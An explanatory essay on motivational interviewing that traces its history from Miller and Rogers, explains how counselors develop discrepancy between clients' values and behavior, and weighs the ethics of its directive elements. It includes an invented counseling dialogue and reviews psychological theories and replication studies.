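# Developing discrepancy in motivational interviewing and the ethics of directive counseling

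## What is motivational interviewing, and in what sense is it directive?

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a way of counseling people who have reasons to change something in their lives but have not done so. The American psychologist William R. Miller first described it in 1983, with problem drinkers in mind. He and Stephen Rollnick, a psychologist who worked in Wales, then developed it through four editions of a textbook (1991, 2002, 2013 and 2023). An MI counselor avoids making the case for change and tries to ask and listen so that the client makes it. The case often rests on a discrepancy, which is a gap between how the client lives and what the client cares about. A father who drinks every evening and wants his children to trust him has a discrepancy, even if he has never considered the two facts together.

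Motivational interviewing (MI) spread beyond alcohol treatment long ago. Miller and Rollnick (2023), in *The Mind and Heart When Helping*, the opening chapter of the fourth edition, count more than 2,000 controlled trials and at least 75 languages, and list dentistry, prisons and sports among the fields that use it. Rollnick and Miller (1995), in *What is motivational interviewing?*, had earlier defined it as a "directive, client-centered counselling style". Client-centered counseling is the approach of the psychologist Carl Rogers, who thought a counselor should not direct. Most of what is distinctive in MI, and most of what troubles people about it, comes from combining direction with a client-centered approach.

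### The drinker who argues back

In the early 1980s, American addiction counselors commonly confronted drinkers about what alcohol was doing to them and pressed them to admit that they were alcoholics. The drinkers often argued back that they held down a job, that their friends drank more, or that they could stop when they liked. Counselors saw this as denial, a symptom of the illness and a reason to press harder. Miller came to suspect that drinkers were arguing largely because counselors were pressing them.

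*Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (Miller and Rose, 2009) describes a trial of behavior therapy for problem drinking that produced a result Miller had not looked for. He trained nine counselors both in the therapy and in accurate empathy, Rogers's term for grasping what a client means and reflecting it back. Three supervisors observed the counselors and ranked them by empathy. The ranking accounted for two thirds of the variance in clients' drinking six months later (r = .82), half at one year and a quarter at two. The behavioral treatments the trial was meant to compare mattered far less. The correlation deserves some suspicion because it is based on only nine counselors and nobody assigned empathy at random, but the result still turned Miller's attention from what counselors deliver to how they talk.

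In 1982, with this puzzle in mind, Miller went on sabbatical to a clinic near Bergen, Norway, where the therapists role-played their most difficult clients for him. Miller (2023) recalls in *The evolution of motivational interviewing* that they kept interrupting his demonstrations to ask why he had asked a particular question or chosen to reflect one of the client's statements rather than another. His answers formed a set of decision rules that he had been following without knowing it. He wrote them up as a discussion paper, and the journal *Behavioural Psychotherapy* published a version in 1983, although he protested that he had no data.

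The main rule was that the client should voice the arguments for change, and the reasoning behind it starts from ambivalence, which means having reasons both for and against a change at the same time. Miller (2012), in *MI and Psychotherapy*, reports as his own clinical experience that most people know the pros and cons of their drinking quite well, even those whom a court or an employer has sent to treatment. If a counselor takes up one side of such a person's ambivalence, the other side is what remains for the client to say. The client says it, and in saying it becomes a little more attached to it. A counselor who wants the opposite result has to leave the case for change vacant so that the client can occupy it. (Miller tied the effect of hearing oneself argue to the theory of cognitive dissonance, among others.)

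In MI, change talk is anything a client says in favor of change, and sustain talk is anything the client says in favor of staying put. The psycholinguist Paul Amrhein persuaded Miller and Rollnick that they had grouped several kinds of speech act together as change talk. Some statements prepare for change by expressing desire ("I wish I could"), ability ("I could"), a reason ("if I stopped, I'd sleep") or need ("I have to"). Others are closer to action and express commitment ("I will") or willingness ("I'd consider it"), or report a step already taken ("I poured it down the sink"). Sustain talk takes the same forms, and Miller notes that the two often occur in a single sentence.

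This vocabulary also replaced the old idea of denial, which early MI texts called "resistance," with two separate ideas. Theresa Moyers, a psychologist and close colleague of Miller's, pointed out that most of what he and Rollnick called resistance was sustain talk, one side of ordinary ambivalence. The rest was friction with the counselor ("You're not listening to me"), which they named discord. Both respond to what the counselor does and are not traits of the client. Miller and two colleagues had some experimental support for this by 1993. They randomly assigned drinkers to two styles of feedback on an assessment of their drinking, delivered by the same counselors. In one, the counselor argued for change and confronted objections; in the other, the counselor listened and drew out the client's own worries. By Miller and Rose's account, clients in the listening condition voiced about twice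 as much change talk and half as much resistance. This is good evidence that a counselor's style alters what clients say in the session, but it doesn't establish that it alters what they do afterward.

### Skills, processes and spirit

Counselors use four basic skills in MI, all of which are also used in other kinds of counseling. An open question invites more than a yes or no ("What worries you about your drinking?"). An affirmation names a strength or effort the client has shown. A reflection states what the counselor thinks the client means, sometimes going a little further than the client's words. A summary brings together several things the client has said.

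Since 2013 Miller and Rollnick have divided motivational interviewing into four processes. In engaging, counselor and client build a relationship in which the client will talk. In focusing, they settle what change the conversation is about. In evoking, the counselor draws out the client's own motives for that change, and in planning, they turn those motives into steps. The whole method depends on focusing, because change talk exists only relative to a goal. "I love my evenings at the pub" is sustain talk if the goal is to drink less, but it may be change talk if the goal is to get out of a lonely life. A counselor therefore can't listen selectively for change talk until someone has set the goal.

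The processes overlap in practice, and a counselor who follows them in strict order can do harm. Miller and Rollnick (2009), in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, describe a trial in which MI had almost no effect on clients' drug use. The manual required therapists to draw up a change plan at the end of the session, whether or not the client was ready. About two thirds of the clients expressed increasing commitment through the session and, as a group, stayed almost entirely off drugs for a year. Amrhein analyzed the speech of the remaining third and found that their commitment had dropped back to zero exactly when planning began. Miller and Rollnick conclude that any skilled counselor would have noticed these clients backing away and dropped the plan. But they have a stake in the method and are explaining the result after the fact, and clients who were going to relapse anyway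 might also have balked at a plan. Still, the recordings show how quickly a client's expressed commitment can fall when a counselor starts planning before the client is ready.

The skills and processes of MI rest on what Miller and Rollnick call its spirit, the attitudes they expect of a counselor. They began to write about it because trainees in their early workshops learned the techniques but then, as Miller recalls, seemed to be trying to "hoodwink" clients into changing. The 2002 edition described the spirit as collaboration, evocation and autonomy. By 2013 the list was partnership, acceptance (which includes respect for the client's autonomy), evocation and compassion, by which they mean a commitment to the client's interests rather than a feeling of sympathy. Miller says they added compassion because practitioners can use some of the same techniques to serve their own interests. In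 2023 they replaced evocation with empowerment but kept much the same idea, that clients already have much of what they need and the counselor's job is to draw it out.

### What Miller kept from Rogers

Nearly all of that spirit comes from Rogers, who held that people change when a counselor understands them accurately, accepts them without conditions and is genuine with them. Miller learned the listening skills that go with this view as a graduate student. In both motivational interviewing and Rogers's counseling, the client does most of the talking, and the counselor avoids diagnosing, correcting or giving unrequested advice. Someone watching a session for five minutes might not be able to tell which kind it was.

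The difference lies in what the counselor responds to. A client who talks freely says more than any counselor can respond to, so every reflection, question and summary is a choice, as the Norwegian therapists had noticed. Miller and Rollnick observe that client-centered counselors had only one common piece of guidance for making this choice, which was to attend to feelings, including those the client has not put into words. MI counselors have another rule, which is to favor what the client says in support of change. Suppose a client says, "It's the only thing that relaxes me, but I can't keep turning up to work like this." A counselor of Rogers's school might reflect how worn out the client sounds. An MI counselor will tend to reflect the second half, ask what has been happening at work, and bring it up again in the summary. The counselor listens respectfully to the first half but does not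 encourage it. Over an hour of such choices, the client hears much more of one side of his ambivalence than he would have if left to himself.

In the 1995 definition, "directive" means that the counselor has a particular change in mind and uses selective questions and reflections to work toward it. Miller and Rollnick write that the counselor "strategically listens for, elicits, and responds selectively to" change talk. Rogers strongly opposed this kind of selective reinforcement, although his student Charles Truax published findings in 1966 suggesting that Rogers did it too. Miller concedes that from a strict person-centered standpoint MI might look like "a genetic anomaly, an unfortunate mutation". He is probably right, because letting clients choose their own direction was close to the center of Rogers's approach, and a counselor who gives that up while keeping the listening skills has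 seriously changed the approach.

Being directive in this sense does not involve giving orders. A counselor who tells a client to quit, or warns of what will happen otherwise, is being directive in the everyday sense, which is what Miller originally objected to. The two senses are easy to confuse, partly because of Miller and Rollnick's later wording. In their 2023 chapter, they place MI in a middle ground of "guiding", between "directing" and "following", and compare the counselor to a guide whom a traveler hires in a foreign country to help him get where he has already chosen to go. Their table of verbs puts "steer" under directing, with "command" and "prescribe", and puts "elicit" and "motivate" under guiding. MI still involves steering, although this wording could suggest otherwise. Miller wrote in the same year that MI involves "preferentially evoking and reinforcing client change talk",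 which restates the 1995 idea.

The comparison to a traveler's guide suits clients who want to drink less and can't get started. It fits badly with the clients for whom Miller says he originally developed the method, whose drinking is a problem but who do not seem motivated to change it. These clients have not asked for guidance, and some see no need to change. With a client who truly has no doubts, Miller says, the counselor's task is "to create some ambivalence". That is hard to reconcile with Miller and Rollnick's earlier assurance, in 2009, that MI cannot manufacture a motivation in someone who has none. Both statements can be true if the client already holds a value that conflicts with the drinking but has not yet connected the two. The counselor would then create the doubt by drawing on a motive the client already had. Developing discrepancy is the part of MI that is supposed to do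 this.

### "Develop discrepancy" in four editions

Developing discrepancy has, a little surprisingly, lost its status as a principle of motivational interviewing. The 1991 edition listed five principles: express empathy, develop discrepancy, avoid argumentation, roll with resistance, and support self-efficacy (the client's belief that they can manage the change). The 2002 edition kept developing discrepancy but cut the list to four by treating the avoidance of argument as part of rolling with resistance. In the 2013 edition, Miller and Rollnick "jettisoned" the principles, in Miller's word, and replaced them with the four processes. Developing discrepancy became something a counselor may do during one of those processes, evoking.

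In the opening chapter of the 2023 edition, Miller and Rollnick define MI and describe its spirit without using the word "discrepancy." The definition now covers growth as well as change, and refers to strengthening people's own motivation and commitment. They describe MI as arising when a helper sees a change that would do the client good but the client is reluctant. That gap is between two people, whereas discrepancy in the older sense is a gap within one person. The chapter still suggests questions that can bring out the older kind, such as what people want to be in the long run and what kind of life they hope to pursue. A client who answers honestly will often notice that their present conduct does not lead there.

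It is not entirely clear why the principles were dropped. Miller cites evidence for other revisions, such as the close attention to types of change talk, which followed Amrhein's research. He offers no comparable finding for the move from principles to processes. Atkinson and Woods raise a similar complaint in *Establishing Theoretical Stability and Treatment Integrity for Motivational Interviewing* (2017). They describe "fundamental changes to the underpinning structure of MI" and ask its developers to be more open about the basis for the changes. Björk is less critical in *Stabilizing a fluid intervention* (2013), a history of the method's first thirty years. On his reading, MI never had a fixed identity for later editions to depart from, because various actors built that identity, and its reputation for working, as they went along. Miller would probably agree in part, since he says that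 he and Rollnick almost completely rewrote the book each time.

As a result, two trials twenty years apart can both report testing "MI" even though the counselors in the first learned developing discrepancy as a principle and those in the second learned mainly to listen for change talk. We can infer little from the demotion about whether the technique works, because Miller cites no result that counted against it.

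## How does a counselor develop discrepancy?

Counselors still learn to develop discrepancy, even though it is no longer one of the principles of motivational interviewing. *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a manual from SAMHSA, the American government agency for substance use and mental health, gives detailed instructions. It describes the technique as a conversation about values, in which the counselor finds out what matters to the client and the two of them then look at the client's behavior in light of those values. The steps are easy to describe, but most of the skill lies in what the counselor refrains from saying, and published guides differ somewhat on how much the counselor should hold back.

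### From a topic to a list of values

The counselor and client first agree on which behavior to discuss. In one of SAMHSA's sample conversations, a client named Marla drinks in front of the television until she falls asleep, and her supervisor has warned her about arriving late. The counselor asks what she would like to change. She thinks she needs to stop drinking for a while, and the counselor asks her permission before making that the topic. A client who has debts and a custody dispute as well as a drinking problem may need much longer to settle on a topic, and will probably argue if the counselor rushes to the drinking.

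The counselor then stops discussing the behavior for a while and asks about the client's life. An open question such as "What matters most to you?" is enough for some people. A pack of values cards can help others, who have only a vague idea of their values or give the answer they think a counselor wants.

The *Personal Values Card Sort* (Miller, C'de Baca and colleagues, 2011) has a hundred numbered cards, each with a value and a short definition. "Dependability", for example, means "to be reliable and trustworthy". The client sorts the cards into up to five piles, from "not important to me" to "most important to me", and can write missing values on blank cards. The client then picks out the five to ten most important values and ranks them. The number of piles can vary, and an earlier version (Miller, C'de Baca and colleagues, 2001) used three. A stricter *Personal Values Card Sort* from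 CASAA, an addiction research center at the University of New Mexico, has fifty cards, a script for the counselor to read aloud and a limit of ten cards in the top pile. The limit is useful because almost every card describes something good, and if a client calls forty of them "most important", the counselor learns little about which values matter most to that client.

The pack contains values that can weigh against drinking, such as "health", "moderation" and "self-control", but also values that can favor it, such as "pleasure", "fun", "excitement" and "risk". A client may honestly put the second group first.

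Miller and colleagues say that much of the benefit comes from the interview after the sorting. The counselor asks what a value means to the client, why it matters, how the client has shown it in daily life and how he or she could be even truer to it. The question about meaning is easy to skip, but the answer can affect whether the client sees a conflict between the value and his or her behavior. A man who takes "family" to mean paying the mortgage may see no conflict with his drinking as long as he never misses work, while another man may take it to mean being good company at dinner. Asking for examples of living up to the value in daily life lets the client begin with something to be proud of.

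None of these questions mentions alcohol or any other problem. The card sort produces a list of values, so the counselor still has to bring the behavior back into the conversation.

### Who names the gap?

A counselor can bring the conversation back to drinking with a question like "Where does drinking fit in with that, if it does?" The last three words let the client answer that it fits well. *Motivational Interviewing with William Miller* (Swanson & Puder, 2023), a set of notes that accompany a podcast interview, suggests asking more bluntly how the behavior stops the client from living by a value, which assumes that it does. It also suggests pointing out the conflict to a client who values fitness and smokes a pack a day. That may work with a client who already partly sees the conflict, but the counselor is then saying what the client is supposed to say. If the aim is for clients to voice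 their own reasons for change, the first question is better, and the counselor should be ready to wait through a silence after asking it.

Even skilled therapists find it hard to let the client make the arguments for change. In *Core Skills in Motivational Interviewing*, Westra and Aviram annotate a therapist's conversation with a mother who worries constantly, and more so since her son hit his head on a pole while tobogganing. She says that her own parents were overprotective and that she wants her son to have fun. The therapist answers at some length in her voice, with sentences that begin "I have other priorities" or "I want to be a different way", and asks whether that is right. Westra and Aviram stress that the client makes the arguments for change, but in much of the dialogue the therapist makes them first and she usually agrees. The therapist also suggests that the side of her that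 wants to stop worrying may be "the real you", and they explain that this wording is deliberate. It seems a lot to assume about someone who has just described being torn. Asking "is that right?" gives her a chance to disagree, but agreeing with a kind therapist is usually easier.

The same conversation shows a second kind of discrepancy, useful when the client believes the behavior serves the value. This mother thinks worrying is part of protecting her son, so there is little point in asking whether it conflicts with caring for him. The therapist instead compares the effects of worrying with its purpose, which is to prevent accidents and let her relax once she has thought of everything. She answers that being so overprotective makes her more anxious. Westra and Aviram suggest that a therapist can also simply ask, "How well would you say that it's working?"

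### Reflecting both sides

Once the client has spoken both for and against change, the counselor can put the two sides together in a double-sided reflection. SAMHSA recommends joining the halves with "and" and putting the change talk second. "But" would cancel the half before it. People tend to respond to the last thing they heard, so a reflection that ends on the client's reasons for change invites more of them.

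One of the manual's examples shows how much a counselor can alter in a single sentence. A pregnant smoker says she knows she should quit, but she tried stopping all at once and it was too hard. The counselor replies that the client is worried about not managing to quit all at once, "and you want your baby to be born healthy". The client put the reason for change first and the difficulty last. The counselor reverses that order and replaces her "should" with "want". This is a safe guess, since most pregnant women want a healthy baby, but the counselor should still listen for whether she accepts it.

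In a summary, the counselor again acknowledges the sustain talk and dwells on the change talk. By the end, the client has heard each reason for change three times, first when saying it, then in the reflection and again in the summary. SAMHSA advises counselors to finish by asking whether they left anything out, which lets the client correct a selective account. The counselor can then ask what the client thinks of the summary. If the answer is mostly sustain talk, the counselor goes back to evoking change talk instead of starting on a plan.

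### Looking back, ratings and test results

A counselor can also develop discrepancy without discussing values directly. The counselor can ask what life was like before the heroin or the drinking and let the client compare it with the present, or ask how life might be different in a year or five years if the client made the change. For people who started using a drug because life was already miserable, the comparison with the past may favor the drug, so the second question is probably safer.

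To get an importance rating, the counselor asks the client to rate from 0 to 10 how important it is to cut down. If the client says 6, the counselor asks, "Why a 6 and not a 3?" To answer, the client has to explain why the change matters as much as it does, and that explanation is change talk. "Why a 6 and not a 9?" asks for reasons not to change. Swanson and Puder suggest asking why the client did not say 0, and then what it would take to reach a higher number. If the client does say 0, the counselor can ask only the second question. The client's reasons may also have little to do with values. Someone might say 6 because beer is expensive, and the counselor would have to ask what else the money is for before a discrepancy appeared.

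Assessment results, such as a blood test or a count of drinks per week, can reveal a discrepancy that the client didn't know about. The danger is that the counselor will use them to build a case against the client. SAMHSA teaches a sequence called elicit-provide-elicit. The counselor first asks whether the client would like the information and what the client already knows, then gives it in small, plain pieces, and finally asks what the client makes of it. With a liver test, the counselor might say that the result is three times the upper limit of the normal range and that doctors take this as a sign of liver injury. Leaving this out to be gentle would be a mistake, but the counselor doesn't add "So you can see that you have to stop," because the client decides whether to draw that conclusion. Even so, the information isn't neutral, because a number means little without a comparison and the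 counselor usually picks the comparison.

A counselor can also develop discrepancy by asking about other people's worries. In an example from SAMHSA's manual, a counselor asks a woman what concerns her husband about her drinking. She says he worries about everything and got upset when she drove a block home from a party. The counselor reflects that he fears a crash or an arrest and that she finds his fear overblown. She then concedes that he may have a point. The same manual warns that motivational interviewing fails if the counselor looks only at conflict with outside pressure, such as a spouse or a court, yet it lists staying out of jail among the things a client might value. The two can be reconciled if what matters is whether the client cares. For example, a client's wish not to frighten his wife is his own value, whereas her ultimatum is outside pressure.

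Some traditional techniques involve a little pretense. In the "Columbo approach", presumably named after the television detective, the counselor keeps asking for clarification and seems unable to see any solution. SAMHSA also includes a reply in which the counselor tells a drinker that he has to keep drinking no matter what it does to his health, hoping he will object, and it is fair to ask whether that is honest.

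### A constructed conversation

The conversation below is an invented example. Martin is 44 and drinks four or five beers most evenings. His doctor sent him to a counselor, and when he sorted the cards, he ranked "dependability" first.

The counselor starts by raising the topic. "Last time you said you'd be willing to talk about the drinking in the evenings. Is that still all right, or is something else more pressing?" Martin says, "No, that's fine. My wife thinks it's a problem. I'm not sure it is." The counselor has named one behavior at one time of day without suggesting that anything is wrong with it.

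"You're not sure. Let's leave it for a minute, then, and look at these cards. You put dependability first. What does that mean to you?" Martin says, "That people can count on me. My dad was always promising things and then not turning up. I swore my kids would never have that." The counselor briefly acknowledges his doubt, then asks about the value he put first. She does not ask why his wife is worried, because he would probably start defending himself.

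"You wanted them to have a father who turns up," the counselor says. "What does that look like in an ordinary week?" "I'm never late to collect them," he says. "I haven't missed one of Joe's matches. Evenings are a bit different, I suppose." The counselor has picked out the promise he made to himself and asked how he keeps it. She passes over his own father, though a counselor of Rogers's school might well have stayed with that subject, since it obviously causes him some hurt.

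"You haven't missed a match. And evenings are different. How?" the counselor asks. Martin gives a longer answer this time. "It's the first time I sit down all day. Work's been brutal. A few beers and my shoulders come down. Last Thursday Joe wanted a lift to his friend's and I told him I was too tired. I wasn't tired. I'd had four." The counselor affirms Martin first so that the question about evenings does not sound like an accusation. The question follows up his one remark that hints at an exception and does not mention alcohol, so Martin is the one who brings it up.

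"Where does the drinking fit in with being someone they can count on, if it does?" the counselor asks. Martin takes a while. "It doesn't, does it? Not after seven. He's stopped asking me for lifts, now I think of it." The conversation has been leading to this question, which connects the drinking to the value Martin ranked first. The counselor leaves out work, which Martin had just mentioned, and the lie about being tired. Martin knows he lied, and hearing it from the counselor would give him something to deny.

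"Those beers are how you get the day off your shoulders, and you want Joe to be able to ask you for a lift," the counselor says. Martin replies, "Yeah. I don't want him deciding at fourteen that there's no point asking. But I'm not going to be one of those people who never has a drink." The double-sided reflection acknowledges what the beers do for Martin and ends on Joe. It omits the self-reproach in "It doesn't, does it?" and turns the observation that Joe has stopped asking into a wish. Martin accepts the wish, then objects to never drinking, which nobody has asked of him.

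"You're not trying to quit for good, and what you do about this is up to you," the counselor says. "Let me see if I've understood. Evenings are your first chance to sit down, and beer helps. You promised yourself your kids could count on you, and mostly they can. After seven, you don't think they can, and you've noticed Joe has stopped asking. What have I left out?" "That I've done it before," Martin says. "Two years ago I cut right down for a couple of months. It wasn't that bad, actually." The counselor mentions the sustain talk briefly, puts Joe at the end, and leaves out the wife's opinion and Martin's early doubt that there was a problem. Martin's correction happens to be change talk about ability, but he could just as well have said that the counselor had forgotten how bad work is.

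"You've cut down before, and it was manageable. So what do you make of all this?" the counselor asks. "Weeknights need to change," he says. "I don't know about weekends." The counselor mentions his past success but saves the obvious question of why it lasted only a couple of months for planning. She also doesn't press him about weekends, because a commitment he had to be talked into would mean little.

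Martin says that work has been brutal, and the counselor never asks about it. If they had agreed to talk about his job, she could have used the same remarks about exhaustion and unreliable evenings to develop a discrepancy between his working hours and his children. Nothing he said made drinking the more important topic, but they had agreed beforehand to discuss it, and that decision determined which of his sentences she repeated to him.

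### When the counselor announces the contradiction

Suppose that, after hearing about Thursday, the counselor had said what many people would be thinking: "You told me being dependable matters more to you than anything. But you drink every night, and you lied to your son about why you couldn't drive him. Don't you see the contradiction?"

"I didn't lie," Martin says. "I was tired. And I've never missed a match. Ask my friends who they'd ring at two in the morning."

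"At two in the morning you'd be over the limit."

"Now you sound like my wife."

The counselor's description is accurate, but Martin has taken back the admission about Thursday and is using his dependability to defend the drinking. His last remark shows discord, and the counselor will have to repair the relationship before doing anything else.

A client in an invented dialogue argues back because the writer chose that response, but there is some evidence that real drinkers react similarly. SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Abuse Treatment* (1999), a predecessor of the 2019 manual, reports that in Miller's 1993 comparison of counseling styles, the more the counselor confronted a client, the more that client drank. Confrontation here included disputing, refuting and sarcasm. The researchers did not randomize the amount of confrontation each client received, and the heaviest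 drinkers may have provoked the most, so the finding doesn't prove that confronting clients makes them drink.

### When to hold back

A larger gap is not always more motivating. The University of North Carolina School of Medicine, following Miller and Rollnick, lists shame, lack of confidence and a goal that feels too distant as obstacles for a client who sees the gap. Counselors have to recognize when a client faces these obstacles.

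Martin's "It doesn't, does it?" stings a little, but he keeps talking. A man who says "I'm a disgusting father" already feels more discrepancy than he can use, and adding to it is likely to make him stop thinking about the subject or stop coming. SAMHSA recommends conveying acceptance and compassion, on the theory that people can look at a larger discrepancy when they don't feel judged. It also warns that too much discrepancy can convince a client that change is impossible. Counselors can judge how much is too much only by the client's reaction. The worried mother in Westra and Aviram's dialogue arrived convinced that she was a bad mother. Her therapist began by asking what good the worry might be doing, and said that it came from caring about her son. A few minutes later, the mother herself brought up the harm it was doing her. When she then called her worrying silly, the therapist disagreed,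 even though calling it silly favored change. Change talk that consists of self-contempt is probably not worth encouraging.

Seeing the gap clearly may not help a client who sees no way to change. A woman who has tried to quit smoking six times already knows that smoking conflicts with living to see her grandchildren, but she needs a reason to think a seventh attempt could go differently. SAMHSA expects that a client who feels the gap but has no hope will keep producing sustain talk. The counselor should try to build her confidence by asking how she has managed other difficult changes, or what she learned from the attempt that lasted longest. A smaller goal may also help. UNC School of Medicine suggests one that is large enough to matter but small enough to seem possible, and Martin's weeknight goal roughly fits that description.

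The hardest case to judge is the client whose values may not conflict with the behavior. UNC School of Medicine's *Facilitating Discrepancy* (2025) gives examples from Miller and Rollnick, including a teenager who regards cannabis as harmless, a cheerful diabetic whose blood sugar has been high for years and a student who failed an exam and doesn't seem to mind. It advises counselors not to be too sure that such people feel no ambivalence, because anyone having the conversation is probably open to change. That inference is too quick, because some of these clients are there out of obedience. The teenager's parents brought him, and a court ordered another client on the list, a parent, into treatment. The paper's advice to go very gradually and remind clients that the decision is theirs is sound whether or not the client is ambivalent.

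These clients may also need different things. The diabetic may not know what high blood sugar does to the eyes and kidneys, in which case the counselor can offer that information. The student may not want to be at college, and the discrepancy worth discussing could be between her course and the life she would like. The teenager, after hearing the facts and sorting the cards, might say that smoking on Saturdays fits well enough with friendship and fun. The counselor can ask what worries his parents. If his answer stays the same, there is no discrepancy to develop at present. It would be a mistake to go back through the cards looking for one, because a determined counselor could find, among a hundred values, one that conflicts with almost anything. When a counselor should not influence the choice, a decisional balance, which gives equal attention to the pros and cons of each option, is the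 better tool.

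## Why would seeing a gap between values and conduct change behavior?

Martin, the drinker in the constructed conversation, decides that his weeknights have to change. He could just as easily have noticed that drinking makes him unreliable, felt bad for an evening and carried on drinking. Psychologists have several explanations for why seeing a gap like his would lead to action, and disagree about which part of the conversation matters.

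### Four ways to relieve the discomfort

In his 1983 paper, Miller took his explanation from cognitive dissonance, a theory that the American psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Festinger thought that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent beliefs and try to make them agree. A drinker might think of himself as a good father but know that he lets people down when he drinks. Miller saw four ways for him to relieve the discomfort. He can drink less, deny that the drinking is a problem, come to believe that he is helpless, or think less of himself, since letting people down is consistent with being a bad father.

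The counselor therefore has to raise the dissonance and direct it toward a change in behavior. Miller warned that raising it without giving the client a way to change may do harm. A client who sees no way to change can still ease the dissonance in other ways on Miller's list, by denying the problem or giving up on himself.

The principles in the 1991 textbook fit together well on this reading. Avoiding arguments gives the client less cause for denial, showing empathy makes self-contempt less likely, and building self-efficacy counters helplessness. Developing discrepancy puts pressure on the client, and the other principles influence how the client responds to it, so using it without them would be fairly reckless.

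People have more than four ways to reduce dissonance, though. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, mention studies of people who do it by treating the matter as trivial or by denying responsibility. Martin could also have decided that dependability mattered less to him than he had thought when he sorted the cards. Dissonance theory allows for all of these responses, so by itself it predicts only that people will reduce the dissonance somehow, not that they will drink less.

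Draycott and Dabbs (1998), in *Cognitive dissonance. 2*, tried to ground MI in dissonance theory more thoroughly than Miller had. They compared the principles and techniques in the 1991 textbook with those of dissonance theory and found a match in every case. They also thought that MI ignored or underused some dissonance research, and they proposed several changes and a more structured procedure. The complete match is less impressive than it sounds, because a theory that covers denial, despair and reform would probably match most kinds of counseling, including confronting a drinker, which also raises dissonance.

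Markland, Ryan and colleagues (2005), in *Motivational Interviewing and Self–Determination Theory*, recount that Miller described developing discrepancy as the active ingredient of MI in 1994, but by 1999 thought dissonance an unnecessarily narrow way to understand it. He and Rollnick came to treat discrepancy as one part of helping clients clarify their conflicts about change and their possible choices. This probably describes what counselors do more accurately, but it explains less about why behavior changes, because a person can understand a conflict clearly and still do nothing.

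### Hearing oneself talk, and checking against a standard

The psychologist Daryl Bem explained many of Festinger's results without appealing to discomfort. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and a colleague paid students to tell someone that a boring task had been fun. Students who got one dollar later rated the task as more enjoyable than students who got twenty. Festinger argued that twenty dollars justified the lie, while one dollar left an inconsistency to resolve. Bem thought that people often work out their own attitudes as an onlooker would. An onlooker who hears someone praise a task for a dollar will assume the speaker means it, and the speaker draws the same conclusion about himself.

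Writers on MI sum up this self-perception theory as "I learn what I believe as I hear myself talk." If Bem is right, a client can change without feeling any conflict, but he must hear himself give reasons for change and believe that nobody made him give them. That would explain why MI counselors avoid arguing and keep telling clients that the choice is theirs. The theory is most plausible when a person's feelings are weak or unclear, so it suits ambivalent clients better than clients who know exactly what they think.

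According to self-regulation theory, people manage much of their behavior roughly as a thermostat manages a room's temperature. They compare their present state with a standard and act when the difference is large enough to notice. This process requires neither discomfort nor speech. A value can serve as the standard, and a client can learn how far he is from it by counting his drinks each week. Someone who never counts has no measurement to compare with the standard, so information alone should sometimes be enough to change behavior. But people can also close the gap by lowering the standard, and they are more likely to do so if they doubt that they can meet it.

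One of Miller's early trials gives this view some support. He offered problem drinkers a "check-up", which combined MI with feedback on how their results compared with other people's. He expected it to lead more of them to enter treatment. Miller and Rose report that it did not, but that the drinkers cut down abruptly compared with people on a waiting list, who also cut down once they had the check-up. A thermostat model predicts this, but so do the other theories, because the drinkers also talked to an MI counselor. The feedback also used other people's drinking as the standard, and a client may not value that standard.

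### Pressure from inside

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory is about the quality of a person's motivation as well as its strength. Markland and colleagues, who include Ryan and Rollnick, propose it as the theory that MI lacked. They describe a continuum from controlled to autonomous motivation, and Martin could be at any point on it. If he cuts down because his wife has threatened to leave, the motivation is external. If he does it because he would otherwise feel like a worthless father, it is "introjected", meaning that he puts the pressure on himself without fully accepting the reason for it. If he does it because he wants Joe to be able to rely on him, he identifies with the goal. The motivation is "integrated" when that goal also fits with the other things he cares about.

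Intrinsic motivation, which lies beyond all of these, means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Miller and Rollnick's 2002 definition of MI referred to enhancing intrinsic motivation, but Markland and colleagues correct this because few people will ever enjoy giving up alcohol. MI can instead promote autonomous motivation, in which the client does something unenjoyable for reasons he accepts as his own. Autonomy doesn't require freedom from influence, so a client who takes a counselor's advice because he agrees with it is still acting autonomously.

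The theory holds that people come to own a reason when those around them support their needs to feel competent, autonomous and connected to others. Markland and colleagues therefore warn that discrepancy may be a "double-edged sword", because a client who sees the gap may move toward integration or may simply start bullying himself. They cite a 1994 laboratory study by Deci and three colleagues, who varied whether participants got a meaningful rationale for a task, an acknowledgment of their point of view, and an emphasis on choice. Participants who got only one of the three took on the task in the introjected way. Markland and colleagues infer that a counselor who develops discrepancy kindly but neglects choice may get an early change that doesn't last and leaves the client feeling worse.

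If discomfort drives change, as dissonance theory holds, shame should work about as well as anything else until the client finds a way to escape it. Self-determination theory predicts more specifically that a client who changes out of shame will give up sooner. Markland and colleagues cite a study of severely obese patients in which those who came to treatment to please others dropped out more often and did worse, while those who developed their own reasons kept more weight off. People who come for their own reasons probably differ in other ways too, so the study is consistent with the theory but doesn't establish it.

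None of these became the official theory of MI. Earnshaw (2021), in a doctoral project on combining MI with cognitive behavior therapy, notes that hypotheses have been proposed about why MI works, but a comprehensive theory specific to MI has not been sought. The closest Miller has come is his 2009 paper with Rose, which proposes a relational part and a technical part. The relational part is that the counselor's empathy and the spirit of MI themselves help people change. The technical part is that skillful MI draws out more change talk and less sustain talk, which leads to changed behavior.

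Miller and Rose diagram a sequence from the counselor's training, manner and methods to the client's change talk, then to commitment and finally to behavior. Recordings of sessions support some of these links better than others. The diagram has no step at which the client perceives a discrepancy, which Miller had called the active ingredient fifteen years earlier. In the newer account, discrepancy matters, if at all, because it gives clients something to say in favor of change.

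### Arguing for a position one opposes

Outside the clinic, psychologists have mostly tested these ideas by asking people to argue for something they oppose. In a 1983 study by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, students who opposed a campus alcohol ban wrote essays about it. Some argued for the ban after being reminded that they were free to refuse, others argued for it because they were told to, and a third group argued against it. The students who had freely argued for the ban moved furthest toward supporting it. The effect was very large (d = 2.40; typical effects in social psychology are around 0.4), but each group had only ten students, and small groups often produce inflated results.

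Vaidis and colleagues repeated the experiment, with some changes, in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. Sleegers (2024), in *When replication fails*, calls it the largest study of cognitive dissonance so far. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view by choice, some wrote one without a choice, and some wrote a neutral essay by choice. Having a choice made no significant difference to their attitudes afterward, contrary to the main prediction. But those who wrote against their own view ended up closer to the position they had argued for than those who wrote the neutral essay.

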